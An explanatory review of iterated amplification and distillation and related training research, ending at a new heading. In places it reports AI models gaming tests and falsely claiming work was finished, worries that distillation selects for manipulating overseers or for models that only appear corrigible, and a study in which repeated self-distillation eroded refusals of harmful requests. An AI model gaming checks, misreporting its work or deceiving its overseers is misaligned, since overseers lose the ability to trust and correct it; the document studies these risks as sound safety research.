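The most relevant test for IDA is to give the old and new models the same extra effort and compare the results. *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) did this with a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. For extra effort, the model proposed eight short sequences of movements, a fixed verifier scored them, and the robot carried out a weighted average that favoured the best. After ten practice attempts at a task, the researchers trained the model on the movements from the successful attempts.

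Across 40 tasks, the original model succeeded 54.1 per cent of the time with one proposal and 76.4 per cent with eight. After training, it succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time with one proposal. In the terms of Nguyen's explainer, amplification gained 22.3 points and distillation lost 5.8 of them. With eight proposals, the trained model succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time, higher than any result from the first round.

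This is direct evidence that a second amplification can improve on the first, but the improvement was uneven. The amplified score rose on 24 tasks, stayed the same on six and fell on ten. Using eight proposals instead of one now added 11.7 points, down from 22.3. When Hiratsuka and colleagues started from a better-trained model, the score with one proposal rose from 83.2 to 86.2 per cent, but the score with eight fell from 90.4 to 89.8. They suspected that the verifier distinguished poorly between good proposals or that training had made the proposals too similar, but couldn't say which.

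In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the weaker model on its own successes from attempts with one proposal and no verifier. With eight proposals, that copy reached 80.8 per cent. So most of the rise from 76.4 to 82.3 per cent might have come from training on successful attempts at the same tasks, whether or not extra effort had produced them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, tried a loop for mathematics that uses no answer key. The model solves a problem, then refines its solution up to ten times, each time seeing its previous solution without being told whether it is right. Training is a form of self-distillation, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The teacher sees a solution the student wrote earlier when the student practises answering, and the next refinement when the student practises refining.

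The table compares percentage scores before and after training. The row for Wu and colleagues is an average across three models and five mathematics competitions.

| Experiment | Extra effort | One try | With extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Majority vote among 256 answers | 60.6 → 74.2 | 72.0 → 80.8 |
| Hiratsuka and colleagues, less-trained model | Eight proposals | 54.1 → 70.6 | 76.4 → 82.3 |
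| Hiratsuka and colleagues, better-trained model | Eight proposals | 83.2 → 86.2 | 90.4 → 89.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Ten refinements | 50.2 → 56.0 | 56.8 → 64.1 |

In the last row, refinement added 6.6 points before training and 8.1 after, probably because training covered refining as well as answering. However, Wu and colleagues trained each model, without the answers, on the same competition questions they tested it on. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one competition and tested it on three others, its single-try accuracy rose by only 2.4 or 3.1 points, depending on the competition.

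### Three rounds in theory

Wu and colleagues also proved that, in the simplest version of their loop, after n exact rounds of training, the model's k-th attempt at a question has the same distribution as the original model's (n + 1)k-th attempt.

Let μ stand for the probabilities of the original model's possible first solutions, and T for the effect of one refinement. The original model's second attempt is then μT, its third is μT², and its k-th is μTᵏ⁻¹. Each round of training adds one original refinement to the first attempt and one to every refinement step. After n rounds, the first attempt is μTⁿ and a single refinement does the work of Tⁿ⁺¹. The k-th attempt consists of the first attempt and k − 1 of these stronger refinements:

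μTⁿ × (Tⁿ⁺¹)ᵏ⁻¹ = μT^((n + 1)k − 1)

After three rounds, one refinement by the new model achieves as much as four by the original. The new model's first attempt matches the original's fourth, its second matches the eighth, and its third matches the twelfth.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. Each refinement must depend only on the question and the latest solution. The student must exactly reproduce the teacher's probabilities for entire solutions, whatever solution it starts from, and the teacher must remain the original model. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples and makes small adjustments token by token, so the 100 training updates weren't 100 exact rounds.

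Under these assumptions, the loop has a ceiling. If the original model's chain of refinements eventually settles into the same stable distribution of solutions whatever the first attempt was, then each further round brings the trained model closer to that distribution but never past it. Training reduces the computation needed to reach those solutions, but the original model could also have reached them by refining for long enough.

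If each refinement corrects a wrong answer with probability f and makes a right one wrong with probability b, accuracy settles at f/(f + b). A model that corrects 4 per cent of its wrong answers and makes 2 per cent of its right ones wrong in each round will level off at 67 per cent. Wu and colleagues estimated this limit at 65.4 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model on two competitions, about 12 points above its accuracy in one try. After training and ten refinements, the model averaged 67.4 per cent on them, slightly above the estimated limit. But the estimates were off by as much as 1.8 points in other comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the model exceeded its actual limit.

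Replacing the frozen teacher with the newest model after every round would speed up progress but wouldn't raise the ceiling. With exact training, one refinement would do the work of two original ones after the first round, four after the second and eight after the third. The third model's first attempt would then match the original model's eighth, instead of its fourth as with the frozen teacher.

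IDA has the same kind of ceiling, because even perfect imitation could only reproduce HCH with less compute. Christiano hoped HCH would be far wiser than one person, whereas a small model refining its own work has a much lower limit. How much the slow process could achieve therefore matters more than whether a loop adds ability or only reduces the compute it requires.

Real training might also exceed the ceiling, because the theorem treats every question separately, while what a network learns from one question can help it with another. This happened to a small extent across the competitions. Such transfer could add ability that no amount of refinement on a single question would have produced, but it could also spread mistakes.

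### Why unfiltered outputs degrade a model

A model gains nothing from training on random samples of its own output, since it already produces such text, and it can lose correct answers that it gives only rarely. Suppose it gives a particular correct answer 0.3 per cent of the time, and its successor trains on 256 of its answers. There is a 46 per cent chance that the sample doesn't include the correct one. A successor that copied the sample exactly would then never give that answer, and neither would the models after it, while common mistakes would survive. Over many generations, this would leave a narrower model that was no more accurate, an effect known as model collapse.

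*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on using old models' text as training data, argues that the published results on model collapse don't apply to real development, because no company throws away all its human-written data and trains only on random output. It also argues that choosing the best of 1,024 samples adds up to ten bits of information. Even a sample with no new facts can record the result of a long computation.

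Hiratsuka and colleagues measured how much it helped to filter out failed attempts from the robot model's training data. With one proposal, the model succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time when they trained it only on its successful practice attempts, and 64.4 per cent when they trained it on all of them. Training on everything still improved on the original model's 54.1 per cent, because the verifier had already improved the movements the model learned from. In unfamiliar conditions, where failures were much more common, training on successes alone added 3.9 points and training on everything added 0.7.

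But filtering doesn't guarantee progress. Kim and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model once on its own correct answers, and accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on new ones. Training the same model instead on correct answers from its RLVR-trained version raised accuracy on new questions by 11.6 points. Both sets of answers had passed the same check, so the RLVR-trained model must have been writing better solutions, not just reaching the right result more often. In RLVR, the model keeps writing new answers as it improves, while a single round of filtering uses only answers from the original model.

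A filter can also be wrong. Some methods without an answer key treat the model's most common answer as correct. Wu and colleagues tested several of them on six AIME questions where the original model's majority answer was wrong. The original model answered these questions correctly 5.7 per cent of the time. After training on majority answers, one version was right 5.0 per cent of the time and two others little more than 2 per cent. Training on refinements instead raised the figure to 12.8 per cent, but the majority answer was still wrong on four of the six questions.

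## What decides which answers the model learns from?

Repeatedly training a model on its own better answers requires some way to tell which answers are better. RLVR uses an automatic check, whereas IDA was supposed to rely on the judgment of a person working with AI assistants. This is the main technical difference between Christiano's proposal and the way companies now train reasoning models, though the difference is smaller for tasks that have no automatic check.

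### A program and a policy memo

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that calculates a library's late fees. With RLVR, the developer writes tests (for example, a book returned three days late should cost 60 pence) and gives full reward to every program that passes them. That includes a program that only looks up the tests' expected results and, unless a test covers it, one that leaves borrowers' records open to anyone. With IDA, the overseer could have assistants run the same tests, but she would also ask them whether the program handles other dates and protects the records. The reward would depend on her judgment of their answers.

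Tests suit RLVR because it is practical to run them millions of times and a persuasive explanation can't change their result. Formal proofs suit it even better, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. People then only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

Suppose the task is to write a memo advising a city whether to build a tram line. This task has no answer key. A program could check that the memo's sources are real and its sums correct, but a model trained only on those checks would earn the same reward for supporting the line as for opposing it. An IDA overseer would ask one assistant to examine the passenger forecast and another to find out who would lose a bus route, then decide how much each answer matters. Her reward would reflect her view of what the city owes the people who lose their bus, which no automatic check includes. It would also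 reflect her mistakes, and a model might learn to exploit them in its memos.

### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Outcome feedback rates only the final result, while process feedback rates each step. Ought's founders came to favour process feedback. IDA is closer to process feedback, because the overseer was supposed to care how the model reached its answer.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They trained some versions of a 70-billion-parameter model only on whether the final answer was right. They trained others on solutions that people had written, or on the model's own solutions, in which people had marked the first serious mistake. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution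 with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

The two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5 per cent for the model trained on outcomes and 22.3 per cent for the model that imitated human solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8 per cent of the outcome-trained model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4 per cent of the imitating model's. When a reward model (a model that scores answers) chose the best of 96 solutions, these reasoning-error rates fell to 12.4 and 4.4 per cent. The reasoning-error rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4 per cent would fall to 2.1 if a solution counted as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, and rise to 22.8 if one rater was enough.

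Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, but its scores agreed more closely with people's marks for individual steps than with those final-answer labels. Training the outcome-based model against these scores cut its reasoning errors to 5.5 per cent without using any human marks for steps. The researchers warned that this result might be specific to GSM8K, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

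In harder mathematics, the goal is often the steps themselves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often rate such proofs as valid.

Google DeepMind's safety team has applied a form of process feedback to agents, which take many actions before a task ends. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a method called MONA, in which the overseer approves or disapproves of each action according to where she expects it to lead. The eventual outcome doesn't affect the reward for earlier actions, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick over several steps, even one the overseer would never notice. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can foresee their benefits. MONA therefore gives up some of what trial and error could discover, much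 as IDA would have.

### Demski's argument against outcome training

Soon after OpenAI announced o1, Abram Demski, a researcher associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that this kind of training brings back the problem of specifying human values exactly. His argument has four steps:

1. Human values involve almost every human concept, and nobody knows how to define them precisely enough for a powerful system to optimise.
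2. Models such as GPT-4 seemed to get around this by learning human concepts from human text. GPT-4, when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, doesn't count killing all living things as a success.
3. The concepts it learned are rough copies. They work for ordinary requests but may fail when a system searches hard for whatever scores best.
4. Training like o1's rewards any pattern that produces better answers. The more a model's behaviour comes from such rewards, the more an error in them matters.

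Demski considered imitating people a relatively safe thing to train for, and worried that with o1 the industry was moving away from it. He saw progress in language models as unexpected good news, and wrote that it had moved him towards Christiano's side in some of Christiano's debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder.

One commenter replied that OpenAI might be using process supervision, in which a second model checks that each step is correct, relevant and understandable. Demski answered that a step can look fine to a judge and still contain patterns that influence the model in ways no reader would notice. He preferred to penalise a model if paraphrasing its reasoning changed its answer, though this would require a very good paraphraser. Other commenters thought reasoning models could be safer than the alternatives if their chains of thought stayed faithful to how they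 reached their answers.

The longest exchange was about how often a model gets feedback. A commenter argued that a system rewarded only at the end of a task lasting a year or more would take far too long to train, so successful systems would get frequent feedback, which would leave them little room to develop a general drive for power. Demski had less extreme cases in mind, such as a single reward for a complete formal proof or for winning a text-based game. He described a scale with ordinary human feedback at one end and chess, where only the result counts, at the other. He thought o1 was moving towards chess. The commenter pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years without trying to gain power outside the game. Demski replied that language models deal with the real world far more than chess programs do.

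Another commenter was reassured that o1's reinforcement learning seemed to reward answers to questions, not actions. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents that repair software and search the web, so that reassurance no longer applies.

Demski's argument has little force for formal proofs, where the check captures almost everything people want. It is stronger for agents, whose checks usually cover only part of the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own evaluations of models on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. One would expect this behaviour from models that had learned to pass tests rather than to do what the tests were meant to check, but these figures alone can't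 show that training caused it.

IDA is also vulnerable, because its later training rewarded the model for winning approval. The proposed safeguard was an overseer that was stronger than the model and could question it about its reasons.

### Models as reward models

When a task has no automatic check, developers often have a language model judge the answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested this on problems whose answers are hard for a program to recognise, because the same equation or matrix can take many forms:

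1. They sampled answers from the model they wanted to improve, which had 1.7 billion parameters.
2. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer right or wrong.
3. A third model, with 32 billion parameters, learned through reinforcement learning to reason about each answer and reach the same verdict.
4. The small model then trained on the third model's verdicts, without an answer key.

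With a judge that had no answer key, the small model's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2 to 43.4 per cent. With a rule-based program that had the correct answers, it rose only to 35.7. The quality of the checking therefore mattered more here than access to the correct answers.

The largest gains required a judge stronger than the learner. When the small model judged its own answers, its average score reached 38.8 per cent, and an older 8-billion-parameter judge barely helped. Christiano also needed an overseer stronger than the model, but planned to build one from a person and copies of the model. Aggarwal and colleagues used larger models, which a company can't do for its strongest model. The self-judging result suggests that some progress is possible without a larger judge, but the gain was less than half as large as with one.

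In another of their experiments, a small verifier agreed with people on 83 per cent of 168 difficult cases, but training a 4-billion-parameter model on its verdicts lowered the model's average across several benchmarks from 13.3 to 9.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 95 per cent of the cases, and training on its verdicts raised the average to 31.8 per cent.

The researchers concluded that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. But training with the rule-based program still raised the average to 16.3, even though the program agreed with people on only 6 per cent of those cases. The researchers had picked the cases because the program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed on them. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will work in training. It may matter more whether the model can find wrong answers that the judge reliably accepts.

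Human judgement plays a small part in this process. People labelled the 168 test cases, but a model graded the answers during training. That is acceptable in mathematics, where people and a good model judge should agree. For the tram memo, it would leave the larger model to judge what the city owes its bus passengers.

### Grading proofs with extra effort

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to IDA because it uses extra effort to produce the judgements as well as the answers. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal flaw), and Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the scores.

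A verifier trained this way can give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's explanations too, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws an explanation described were real. Using the meta-verifier's grades to train the verifier raised the average quality of its explanations from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

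The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. If its output has the right format, its reward is:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the grade for its explanation. If a proof has a fatal flaw, s is 0, and the model gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting this and explaining the flaw correctly. If it calls the proof perfect, it gets nothing. The reward for a perfect proof that the model assesses correctly is 1, so honesty about a failure is rewarded much less than success.

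As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and marking them took the mathematicians longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.
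4. The verifier trains on these labels, and the proof writer trains against the improved verifier.

In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Mathematicians graded the finished model's proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

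This is amplification of the overseer. Many copies of a model can check a proof more thoroughly than one copy can, and the next verifier learns to reach the same verdict with less computation. As with Christiano's reliability amplification, though, extra copies don't help catch a kind of flaw that they all miss.

Human judgement shaped the marking scheme and the first scores, and models then took over work they had learned from people, as Christiano had also planned. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so the method has succeeded on a subject where it hardly matters whose judgement the model learns.

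### Written principles

For questions about how a model should behave, companies increasingly write down principles and have a model apply them. OpenAI used this approach to train its o-series reasoning models, as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model difficult requests together with the relevant part of its safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
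3. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns both the policy and how to reason about it.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's answers.

The second and fourth steps are a form of self-distillation, with the policy as the extra information f. o1, which was trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that look dangerous. Other researchers have since used the method to pass safety behaviour from strong models to weaker ones. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger teacher models gave safer answers on the training data.

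People wrote the policy but didn't have to write or label example answers. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because labelling is slow and expensive. As a result, a model's output also determines how the policy applies in each case, including cases the policy's writers never imagined.

Anthropic relies on the model's interpretation even more. In January 2026, it replaced its earlier list of principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind its guidance, because rigid rules can work badly in unexpected situations. Its model Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, produce answers that fit it and rank possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude. The company treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns that the model may not always live up to it.

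This resembles IDA's loop, with each version of Claude helping to train the next. But IDA's overseer was a person, who could read a particular tram memo and notice something she had never thought to write down. A constitution contains only what its writers put into words, and the model has to supply the rest from what it learned in earlier training. Much of that came from human text, so the model's judgement isn't foreign to people, but no particular person has endorsed it.

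### People with AI assistants

Google DeepMind still pursues IDA's original aim in a research programme it calls amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from an ideal in which the overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always judges the output correctly. A superhuman system will act for reasons people wouldn't understand by default, so the programme aims to use the AI itself to explain them. People generally stay involved, though the document leaves open what they should do.

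*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately an AI system and people fact-checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI system broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people without help and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote among them.

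The researchers then combined the two, using people's majority verdicts for the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about and the AI's verdicts for the rest. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. The combination raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

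Showing people more of the AI's work made things worse, because they relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. As they gained practice, even seeing the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm.

This is good evidence that a person with an AI assistant can improve on a judge that is better than the person. But the combined method accepted the AI's verdict wherever the AI was confident, and the published percentages imply that about 125 of those verdicts were wrong. An overseer who steps in only when the AI is unsure can't catch an AI that is confidently mistaken or deceiving her. The experiment measured only the quality of the ratings and didn't train a model on them. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* adds that the experiment covered a single subject and type of task.

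Most of the DeepMind team's work on amplified oversight concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Shah and Farquhar write that the team hasn't yet published its debate experiments, but it has published a theoretical advance on a problem that also affects IDA. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that nobody can tell which one contains the error. In the new version of debate, the opponent only has to give a probability for each claim, not find the error. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is wrong, and its own confusing argument makes that hard.

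*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 paper on iterated amplification as an inspiration. It presents a system that helps non-programmers describe a website they want. A model divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each decision, the model revises the rest of the tree, and at the end another model writes a detailed specification.

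The researchers scored each specification by the share of the user's actual requirements it met. With GPT-5, the score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.55 compared with 0.36, which is the 54 per cent improvement reported in the paper's abstract. But Google's coding tool scored 0.46 with no conversation, so the gain over it was only 19 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain over Anthropic's coding tool was about 4 per cent.

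Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it whenever the user answered "don't care". This raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on expert-style evaluation raised it to 0.559. So feedback from a non-expert can, in principle, improve a model a little. But another language model simulated nearly all the users, and the only human user worked through ten cases.

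The system is still guided by the user's wishes, but it reverses part of IDA's arrangement, because the model splits the question and the person answers the small parts. It finds out what the user wants before the work begins, but doesn't help the user check the finished website.

### When the evidence overlaps

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that existing methods can combine small judgements into a reliable large one. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree about what makes an answer good. People can easily judge answers to some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, so training a model on human approval teaches it to make mistakes that people don't notice.

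Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe. Suppose ten research papers each conclude that the system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. The combined conclusion can therefore be badly overconfident even if each paper seems sound to its author.

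IDA's tree is vulnerable to this because each person sees only a small part of the question. For the tram memo, one assistant might report on passengers, another on ticket revenue and a third on traffic. If all three used the same population forecast, the overseer would see three findings that agree and might count one piece of evidence three times. The assistants could also list their assumptions, but those lists would leave out shared errors that come from the models' common training.

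Bowkis and colleagues say that iterated amplification, debate and a related scheme don't yet solve this. Some of the small questions, they say, will still need difficult judgement, such as how much can be inferred about one model from an experiment on another. Splitting a question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether that holds here.

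These critics know the approach well. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four, proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei in 2018, and the paper credits Christiano with discussing correlated uncertainty in 2020. Their argument is theoretical, and the problem it describes also affects committees of human experts. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes, but a company that wrongly concludes a powerful system is safe may not get the chance to correct itself.

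The paper suggests having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. It also proposes testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and the overseers can't, so that researchers can tell whether the combined judgement was right.

### Endorsement and human judgement

IDA's second feature was that the model trains on what the overseer endorses, with no outside reward. RLVR lacks this feature by design. Training on a judge's verdict or a written policy has part of it, since the reward is an endorsement, but the overseer is usually a model working alone. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the closest match because copies of its overseer do extra work that makes the overseer stronger. However, the overseer learned its standard from scores for proofs, where endorsement and correctness are nearly the same.

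The third feature, human judgement at the base, survives only in part. People write the tests, marking schemes and constitutions, and sometimes score the first examples. They rarely decide how to split a question, and they don't return in each round with better assistants to judge the next model. Amplified oversight would restore that role, but its published experiments haven't yet trained a model on the judgements of real people with AI assistants.

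## Does good behaviour survive repeated distillation?

IDA's safety argument requires each round of amplification and distillation to leave the model as well aligned as its predecessor. Critics questioned this premise in 2018, when nobody could test it on capable language models. Researchers can now test parts of it, and the results are mixed. Some models have passed good behaviour on to their successors, and one student became safer than its teacher. But other models that refused harmful requests have learned to comply with most of them by training on their own answers, which were harmless at first.

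### Well behaved or merely weak

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that a system may behave well only because it can't do much. A spam filter, for example, serves its users as long as it has no influence over which messages people send. In IDA, each new model takes on harder tasks and has more ways to carry them out. Showing that A[n+1] does A[n]'s job as well as A[n] did is therefore not enough, because the new model also has to behave well on tasks that no earlier model has tried.

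A flaw can also exist from the start and do no harm for several rounds. One commenter imagined an AI whose electricity use grows tenfold each round. If it started at one watt, it would use 10 gigawatts after ten rounds, but nobody would have a reason to object to the first few.

Christiano answered that by alignment he meant more than good behaviour at a model's current level of power. An aligned model must also judge stronger models in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge the models after them. Armstrong agreed that alignment defined this way would carry over from round to round, but he found it much harder to believe in, because a person and a weak first model would have to start a chain of judgements that stays sound for models far more powerful than either of them.

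Armstrong also worried that distillation could select for manipulation. If H asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops at the first acceptable one, distillation favours whatever gets H's acceptance fastest. After a few more rounds, the model may be very good at manipulating H without anyone intending it. If H looks for signs of corruption, training favours models that look uncorrupted, and a corrupt model may be better at this than an honest one. Armstrong admitted that developers could easily fix his particular examples, but he wanted a principled reason to believe that no others remained.

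### What an inexact copy loses

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and considered this the most interesting idea in the proposal. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, sets out his doubts about inexact imitations. He expected exact imitation to be harder than outperforming the person. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pen and paper. The first model would therefore be an inexact copy of the person, and the second would be an inexact copy of a team of those copies.

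How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would be fairly safe. A copy that merely passed for human might not be, because it could have any harmful habit that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real and that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures in training, and he wanted to build each model without them. An inexact copy would then make plenty of mistakes without pursuing a harmful aim. A stronger overseer with some access to the model's thinking would look for hidden side effects, and other techniques would search for rare situations where the model might fail badly. Christiano called both problems hard. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could show that either the oversight or the reliability was impossible,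 "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed".

### Ten rounds at 1 per cent

Even small losses of good behaviour add up over many rounds. Suppose each round spoils a model's behaviour in 1 per cent of the situations where it still behaves well. About 90 per cent of the good behaviour would remain after ten rounds (0.99¹⁰), but only about 37 per cent after 100. Developers could make each model only slightly stronger than the last, so that it is easier to check, but they would then need more rounds to reach the same ability.

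Real losses may not be independent. If each round repairs half of the damage it inherits and adds one percentage point of its own, the total damage never exceeds two points. But a damaged model may be a worse judge of its successor. If the first round spoils one per cent of the good behaviour and each later round spoils double the previous percentage of what remains, only 18 per cent is left after seven rounds. Losses can also have a common cause, such as a flaw missed by all overseers descended from the same model.

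Christiano expected successive rounds to correct errors in a model's alignment rather than compound them. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he compared the usual picture of AI alignment to walking on a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He argued that a model that only roughly knows what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer wants it to understand better, so it would help build successors that do. But a model with slightly wrong goals of its own would want to pass those goals on.

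The essay acknowledges that one large enough error could throw a model out of the ravine, and that corrigibility doesn't protect a model from failing on unusual inputs. One reader suspected that many models would only seem corrigible, until they were strong enough to stop deferring to anyone. An overseer who saw only their behaviour and explanations might not be able to tell these models from corrigible ones.

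This hope doesn't depend entirely on IDA. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats agents that do only what their supervisors would want as one foundation of Christiano's work, and IDA's algorithms as another. If the loop failed, that alone wouldn't prove that such agents are impossible.

### Safe answers, unsafe model

In October 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues published the most direct test so far of what repetition does to a safe model. They used self-distillation, in which a model learns from itself with extra information in the prompt, so each update was a round of its own. The main experiment went as follows:

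1. The researchers took two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4.
2. They collected 20 harmful requests, all of which both models refused or answered safely.
3. They gave the teacher a short cue along with each request. One cue was "I like Owls" and another was "Excellent". Neither made the original models more willing to comply. A third cue, which served as a control, told the model not to help.
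4. They trained the model on one answer at a time, moving its predictions towards the teacher's.
5. They tested the trained models on two sets of unsafe requests, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, which contained none of the 20 training requests.

Phi-4 initially complied with 26 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen3 with 31 per cent. When the teacher wrote the answers and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose to 94 per cent for Phi-4 and 97 per cent for Qwen3. The increase was smaller when the student wrote the answers. The table gives the trained models' compliance rates on SORRY-Bench, including those from two variations on the experiment.

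| Training requests | Extra information | Teacher writes the answers | Student writes the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful requests | "Excellent" | Phi-4: 94, Qwen3: 97 | 47 to 57 for the two models |
| 20 harmful requests | A simulated user's comments | Qwen3: up to 64 | Qwen3: up to 55 |
| Specially selected harmless requests | "Excellent" | Phi-4: 70, Qwen3: 83 | Phi-4: 70, Qwen3: 53 |

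"I like Owls" had a similar effect, raising compliance to 89 per cent in Phi-4 when the teacher wrote the answers and to 73 per cent in Qwen3 when the student wrote them. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same, so repeated self-distillation doesn't always make a model less safe. The text the teacher reads affects the result, even when it looks irrelevant to the request.

The simulated user was another language model, which the researchers told to accept refusals and not push for an answer. At first it praised the student for refusing, but the student's compliance still rose. This version is closer to how a developer might train a model on conversations with the public.

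The researchers suspect that a cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in the teacher's answer, and that repetition amplifies the change. Their measurements fit this explanation: the trained model differed from the original mostly at the start of its answers. Earlier research found that ordinary safety training also works mainly on those first tokens, so if the model no longer begins with a refusal, there may be little else to prevent a harmful answer.

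Behaviour worsened more in larger models, perhaps because they respond more strongly to their prompts. After training with "Excellent", compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion.

If Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 74 to 6 per cent over 200 updates, each update would remove on average only about 1.25 per cent of the remaining refusals, so no single update would have to look alarming. The models also kept their performance in mathematics and instruction following, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the drop in refusals.

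The experiment has several limits. Most of the training used a narrow set of harmful requests, and randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect. The researchers had to search for harmless requests that did, and even those raised StrongREJECT scores much less, to at most 24 per cent. But mixing random harmless requests with the harmful ones didn't prevent the problem.

The researchers tested only two families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. They reported results from the stage of training with the highest compliance scores on a separate set of requests, and excluded models that had started to produce nonsense. The figures therefore show how bad the problem can get rather than where a typical run would end.

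The training also wasn't meant to teach anything useful. The cues contained no hints or corrections, and the researchers leave open whether safety would also erode while a model learned to program. IDA requires a stronger overseer to inspect the model between rounds, but this experiment had none. Even a standard safety test would have revealed such a large increase in compliance with harmful requests. Refusing those requests also isn't the same as corrigibility, so the experiment provides little evidence about Christiano's ravine.

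### Traits in unrelated data

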